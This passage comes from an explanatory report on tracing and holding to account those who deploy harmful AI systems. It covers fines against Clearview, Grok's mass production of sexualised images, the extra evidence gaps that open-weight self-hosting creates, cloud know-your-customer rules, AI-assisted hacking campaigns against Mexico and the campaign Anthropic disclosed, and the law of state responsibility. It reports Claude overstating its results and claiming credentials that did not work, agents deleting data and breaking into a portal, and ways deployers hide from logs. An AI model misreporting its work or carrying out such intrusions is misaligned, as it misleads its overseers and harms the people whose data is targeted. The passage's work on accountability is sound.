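| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more for not complying |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |

The EU fines total €95.7 million, excluding the extra Dutch penalty, and there is no public sign that any authority has collected any of the money. Clearview called the Dutch decision unenforceable, saying it had no offices or customers in the EU. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, arguing that European authorities had found no way to enforce their decisions. A criminal case could at least make travel to Europe risky for the managers.

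Clearview appealed the British fine, and in 2023 a tribunal overturned it for lack of jurisdiction, because the company sold its tool only to foreign law enforcement and security agencies, whose activities lay outside the scope of British data protection law. A higher tribunal reversed this decision in October 2025. It held that the exclusion protects foreign states but not private companies that sell to them, and that Clearview's own collection of photos was related to monitoring people in Britain. It sent the case back for a decision on the rest of the appeal, more than three years after the regulator had issued the fine.

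British and Australian officials investigated Clearview together under their memorandum of understanding. The cooperation worked well enough, and both found that the company had broken their laws. An Australian tribunal upheld the regulator's jurisdiction in 2023. But a year later the privacy commissioner announced that she would take no further action against the company, even though it had never shown that it complied with her predecessor's order to delete Australians' photos.

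Cooperation between investigators couldn't help regulators collect their fines from Clearview, because American courts generally don't enforce foreign fines. Victims in the United States did better by suing at home, where courts could enforce a judgment against the company. They sued mostly under an Illinois law on biometric data, and in March 2025 a federal court in Chicago approved a settlement that gave them a 23% stake in Clearview, then worth an estimated $52 million.

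### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photos. Grok often posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Nobody had to trace the model, because Grok replied under its own name and its developer, xAI, also owned X.

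Many authorities acted within weeks:

| Date in 2026 | Authority | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | European Commission | Ordered X to keep documents about Grok until the end of the year |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the UK's online-safety regulator | Opened an investigation into X |
| 14 January | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation, and two days later demanded that xAI stop |
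| 26 January | European Commission | Opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms |
| 3 February | Paris prosecutors | Searched X's French offices in a wider criminal investigation |
| 3 February | The UK's Information Commissioner | Opened investigations into X's Irish company and xAI |
| 17 February | Ireland's Data Protection Commission | Opened an inquiry as X's lead authority |

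The Commission's order to keep documents served the same purpose as a police preservation request, and the Commission issued it before opening a formal case. The order also covered evidence of what the company knew, which a request for one session log would not cover.

Coordination was strongest where the law already assigned the work. In the EU, the Commission took charge of X's duties as a platform, and Ireland handled its duties under the GDPR. In Britain, Ofcom and the Information Commissioner divided the case similarly and kept in contact. Indonesia and Malaysia seem to have made their own decisions a day apart, and the Philippines followed a few days later. On 23 February, 61 data protection authorities issued a joint statement on AI-generated images of real people. It warned companies to prevent abuse and protect children, but it was not binding and was not a joint investigation.

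X limited Grok's image tool to paying users on 9 January. Less than a week later, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothes, and that X would block users from generating such images where this was illegal. It is unclear which authority prompted these changes, since X faced pressure from all of them, and from angry users and advertisers, at the same time. When Reuters journalists tested Grok afterwards, it still made some sexualised images, even when they told it that the people in the photos had not consented.

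The three Asian governments restored access within about three weeks, after X promised safeguards. The formal investigations were much slower. In late March, when the court in Amsterdam ordered xAI to stop, none of the Commission, Ofcom, the Information Commissioner or the Irish authority had announced a final decision on the images. The court could move faster partly because it only had to decide whether to stop the tool for now. EU legislators then amended the AI Act to ban, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that make such images.

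In April the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the US Justice Department had refused to help the French investigation, which it regarded as an attempt to use criminal law to control speech on an American platform. The French prosecutors had already searched the offices in Paris, so they had some evidence, but they couldn't count on American help to get records held in the United States.

The blocks and the Amsterdam order worked because xAI had Grok users in those countries and stood to lose them or pay a daily penalty. A German regulator would have similar leverage over the US company, which sells its model in Berlin. If the Singapore firm had no German customers, the regulator could not threaten it with losing them.

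## What if the deployer hides, hosts the model itself or works for a state?

So far, the firm in Singapore has used a model hosted by a US company, whose session logs have been the best way to find the firm. If the firm had instead downloaded an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, its agent could have deleted the same archive, but no outside company would have a log of the session.

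### An agent without a model host

The developer of an open-weight model usually can't tell who is running a copy. If the German police asked about the deletion, the developer would have no account to look up and no way to suspend the agent. A canary would appear only in the firm's own logs, if the firm kept any. The firm could also switch off any watermark.

Hosts scan their sessions for misuse and sometimes find an attack before the victims do. When a deployer runs the model itself, nobody outside can scan the sessions, so the victims lose this early warning too.

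Open weights cause the problem only when the firm runs the model itself. If it used an inference provider instead, the provider would have an account and possibly session logs. Chocron and colleagues therefore include such services in their canary protocol and exclude only agents whose operators run the model themselves.

Many deployers have to rent the hardware needed to run a large model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 500 gigabytes, so it needs at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A model with eight billion parameters takes up about four gigabytes and can run on a laptop.

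| Evidence | Hosted closed model | Open-weight model on a rented server | Open-weight model on the firm's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in and out | Host's session logs | The firm's logs, if any | The firm's logs, if any |
| Account and payments | Model host | Cloud provider | Perhaps the shop that sold the machine |
| Watermark | If the developer applies one | If the firm leaves it on | If the firm leaves it on |
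| Weights to fingerprint | With the developer | On the server, until the firm deletes them | On the machine, if police seize it |

The storage company's log still contains a network address, wherever the model runs. If the address belongs to an internet provider in Singapore, the German police can ask Singapore who was using it, and they no longer need help from the United States. But a deployer who connects through Tor or a series of rented servers can hide the address, and the police would then have no session log to use instead.

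Deployers also make mistakes that help investigators find them. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, followed two hacking campaigns in Latin America in 2026 through servers and certificates that the attackers had left exposed. The attackers used commercial models, but someone who runs an open-weight model could be just as careless. Unit 42 considers such mistakes the most reliable way to track inexperienced attackers who use AI. In these campaigns, the mistakes led researchers to machines and likely targets, but not to a publicly named person, and researchers may never notice careful attackers.

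### Do computing providers have to identify their customers?

If the firm rented its server, the cloud provider might know only the name the firm chose to give. India has one of the stricter rules on identifying customers. Since 2022 it has required data centres, cloud companies and VPN services to record each customer's verified name and address and their purpose in hiring the service, and to keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. Several VPN companies responded by removing their servers from India.

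The US government proposed a similar rule in January 2024. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer?* explains that it would have required cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and ensure that foreign resellers had identification programmes too. The AI law database AGORA lists the proposal as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. No final version seems to have followed.

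A narrower American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres to carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including checks on who owns or controls them. This export control is meant to stop companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries from training advanced models on American chips abroad. Under related rules published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, buyers of certain chips sold to China and Macau must check their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

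According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the remote-access part of the November rule requires a licence only for chips used in a data centre that supplies companies from the listed countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The trillion-parameter model fits on seven, or about 1% of the threshold. A data centre could therefore comply with this part of the rule and still know little about a small customer whose agent deleted an archive.

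The EU requires companies that register domain names to verify their customers' details, but it has no comparable general rule for companies that rent out servers.

### The case for publishing weights

A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to another company. Researchers can study how the model works, and many published tests of watermarks and fingerprints depended on this access. Customers can keep using the model if its developer raises prices or closes down. The lack of a session log also protects people with good reasons for secrecy, such as a journalist working on leaked documents.

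Attribution becomes permanently harder, because a developer can't recall the copies. At a congressional hearing in December 2025, the security investor Michael Coates raised a related concern, that American developers can build safeguards into their own models but will lose that control as China's models catch up. His testimony is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

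Chocron and colleagues note that even malicious deployers often choose hosted models, because these are easy to use and more capable. For now, this limits how much open models hurt attribution, but it will matter less as open models improve, and some harmful acts, such as deleting an archive, don't require the best model. The case for publishing a model's weights is strongest when the model adds little to what attackers can already download. If it is much better than those models at breaking into computers, the loss of traceability is a serious reason not to publish them.

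### Hosted models under false names

A deployer can also use a hosted model under a false name. It might open an account with someone else's details and a stolen card, or buy access from a reseller that doesn't check customers' identities. The host then has a detailed session log attached to the wrong person, but investigators can still learn from it what the customer was looking for, what language they wrote in and when they worked.

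Outsiders were the first to find an attacker's conversations with Claude from a campaign against Mexican government bodies. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, was looking for signs of recent attacks when it came across publicly exposed evidence, including long exchanges in Spanish. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Gambit concluded the attacker had stolen 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the records probably include companies, dead people or duplicates.

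Gambit announced its findings in late February 2026 and published a technical report on 10 April. Accounts differ on how long the campaign lasted and how many people carried it out. Claims Journal describes about a month of activity from December, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* says it continued until mid-February. Live Science refers to a small group of attackers, but Chocron and colleagues describe a lone operator.

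Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts involved. OpenAI also banned accounts and said its tools had refused the attacker's requests. Gambit disagrees, saying the attacker got useful advice from ChatGPT. Dragos, a security company, examined more than 350 files from the intrusion at Monterrey's water utility. Its *AI in the Breach* also says the attacker used OpenAI's models for analytical work. This second opinion is useful, though Gambit asked for it and may have supplied the files.

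Several of the supposed victims disputed the findings. The electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months, and the state of Jalisco denied a breach. The tax authority dismissed the report, according to SC Media. These denials are weak evidence against the findings, since an organisation may have missed an intruder or be embarrassed to admit one.

Gambit has not linked the attack to a specific group, though it doubts that a foreign government was involved. Anthropic and OpenAI know which accounts made the calls, but nobody has publicly named the person behind them. If the account details are false, even a successful Mexican request to the United States might produce only an invented name and a payment record to follow up.

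### The espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed

In the other large case, the model host, Anthropic, discovered the attack itself. Automated checks flagged suspicious use of Claude in mid-September 2025, within about two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Staff then investigated for ten days and banned accounts as they found them. The attackers had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broken into a handful. Logan Graham of Anthropic told the congressional hearing that the attackers had used a private network to hide where they were connecting from.

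Anthropic told the authorities and some of the affected organisations, then published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* in November 2025. The report attributes the campaign to "a Chinese state-sponsored group" but doesn't explain why. Anthropic had "high confidence" in this conclusion, according to a statement quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Graham also used the phrase "high confidence" in his written testimony, but described the group as sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party.

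Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, explained in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* why Anthropic linked the attackers to the Chinese state. Their infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and their targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. They also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he had other evidence he couldn't disclose.

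The working hours are the weakest clue. China shares its time zone with Singapore, Taiwan, the Philippines and Western Australia, and attackers elsewhere could choose to work Chinese office hours. The overlap with earlier groups could be much stronger evidence if investigators attributed the earlier attacks correctly, but outsiders can't judge the overlap without the technical details.

Critics objected to the lack of those details. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Toby Murray makes the same criticism in the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted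 to know how often humans had to intervene. Klein replied that Anthropic had privately shared indicators with companies and research labs it had agreements with.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could build their own. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, to send Washington a message. Their choice would also make sense if they had only loose ties to the state, or none.

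Anthropic had a good reason to keep some evidence private, since publishing it would show attackers what to change. It also had a policy interest in the conclusion, because Graham argued at the hearing for restricting China's access to advanced chips. This doesn't make the attribution wrong. Anthropic had the session logs, so it was in a much better position to judge than its critics. But a government that wanted to act against China would need to examine the evidence itself.

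However, Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results during the campaign and sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work. This is a reason not to dismiss the Mexican denials based on those logs alone.

### When is an attack a state's own act?

"State-sponsored" has no fixed legal meaning. The usual test comes from articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The articles aren't a treaty, but international courts treat many of their rules as binding custom.

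A state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, such as its army or intelligence service, even if officials exceed their orders. It is also responsible for what private people do on its instructions or under its direction or control. The first rule covers a hacker on a ministry's staff. If the hacker is a contractor, an accuser normally has to show that the state ordered or controlled the attack.

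A state's control over a private group is difficult to prove. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that the United States was not responsible for all the abuses committed by the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, even though it had financed, trained and equipped them and helped choose their targets. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted "overall control" of an organised group as enough, but the ICJ rejected that looser test for state responsibility in 2007. By the ICJ's standard, a government could pay for a hacker's Claude account without becoming responsible for everything the hacker did with it.

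The rule on state organs might also apply to accidents. AISI is part of the British government, so its staff's work counts as the UK's own conduct. It is unsettled whether this includes an AI agent's attack on a stranger if nobody at AISI wanted the attack. OpenAI is a private company, so the rule doesn't cover its agent's break-in at the Medicare portal.

### From a customer to a government

Suppose investigators are 95% sure which account ran an attack. If they are right, they are 90% sure that a particular contractor used the account, and if that is right too, 70% sure that a ministry instructed him. The probability that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 60%. Most of the doubt is about whether the ministry instructed the contractor, which the model host's records may not show.

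A payment from a state-owned company would be a useful lead but wouldn't prove that the state instructed the contractor, because international law generally treats such companies as separate from the state. The contractor might also have worked for the ministry but hacked for his own profit in his spare time. Proof of instructions is more likely to come from intercepted messages, a defector or the contractor himself. A government may be unwilling to reveal such sources in court.

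The ICJ requires "fully conclusive" evidence for exceptionally serious accusations against a state, but there is no agreed standard for public accusations outside court. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, which included Chinese and American members, agreed that accusations should be substantiated. It also warned that even if an attack appears to come from a country's territory or infrastructure, that may not be enough to attribute it to that country's government. Many governments nevertheless say they have no legal duty to publish their evidence.

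The accuser must also show that the state broke international law, which doesn't generally forbid peacetime espionage, although nearly every country makes it a crime under its own law. Even if China directed the campaign that Anthropic found, the victims' governments would need to explain which international obligation China had violated. A government would have a stronger case against a state that destroyed data or disabled a hospital.

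### Must a state stop attacks from its territory?

A government may have a separate duty not to let others use its territory to harm another state. The classic case began in 1946, when two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The ICJ never established who laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and failed to warn the ships. The court also allowed Britain to rely more heavily on circumstantial evidence, since Albania controlled the area where any direct proof would be found.

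This reasoning is attractive for AI incidents because the victim's government wouldn't have to prove who gave the orders. If Germany told Singapore that an agent there was deleting archives across Europe, and Singapore did nothing, Germany could complain about the inaction. But Singapore would be responsible only if it knew about the harm and could take reasonable steps against it. Many lawyers think the harm must also be serious, which one woman's lost photos probably wouldn't be.

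Governments disagree about whether the duty applies to computer networks. Germany, France and the Netherlands say it does. The United States, Britain and Israel have said they don't see enough state practice to establish a legal rule, and the UN experts included the duty in 2015 only as a voluntary norm. The American position is especially important because several of the largest model hosts are in the United States.

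Supporters of a binding duty want to prevent governments from sheltering hackers while denying any connection with them. Opponents worry that the duty would encourage governments to monitor everyone's traffic and would be unfair to poor countries with few investigators. A narrow version, which applies only after a credible warning, would largely answer the concern about fairness and partly answer the one about monitoring. It would do little against a government that claims to have investigated and found nothing.

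### When the suspect's state refuses to help

A country that refuses to help investigators can withhold only the evidence inside its borders. Investigators can still collect evidence held elsewhere, which might be session logs in California, a rented server in Frankfurt and payment records in London. The model host can also close the accounts without anyone's permission.

Prosecutors can also charge the suspect and wait for him to travel. German prosecutors obtained an arrest warrant in 2020 for Dmitry Badin, a Russian military intelligence officer accused of hacking the German parliament in 2015. There is no public sign that anyone has arrested him. The approach worked better against Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security. Belgian police arrested him in 2018, and Belgium extradited him to the United States, where a court sentenced him to 20 years in prison for trying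 to steal aviation secrets. He returned to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

Sanctions don't require an arrest. Since 2019 the EU has been able to freeze the assets of people responsible for significant cyberattacks and ban them from entering. It used this power against Badin in October 2020. Under its rules, sanctioning a person is separate from finding a state responsible, so the EU can act before it has enough evidence against a government. It still needs evidence against the person, who can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

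A government can respond to the state itself with unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats. If the state has broken international law, the victim's government can also take countermeasures, which are proportionate, non-forcible breaches of its own obligations to that state, meant to make it stop or compensate the victim. Countermeasures are risky when the evidence is uncertain, because a government that takes them against the wrong state has itself broken international law. Taking the dispute to the International Court of Justice is safer, but the accused state must have accepted the court's jurisdiction.

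These measures wouldn't compensate the woman in Germany unless her government negotiated a payment. If a foreign intelligence service had deleted her photos, a German court would probably dismiss her claim, because states are generally immune from foreign lawsuits over governmental acts. Courts in other countries have disagreed in similar cases. In 2017 an American appeals court dismissed a claim that Ethiopia had put spyware on a man's computer in Maryland, because part of the alleged wrong had happened abroad. In 2022 an English court let a Saudi satirist living in London sue Saudi Arabia over spyware on his phones.
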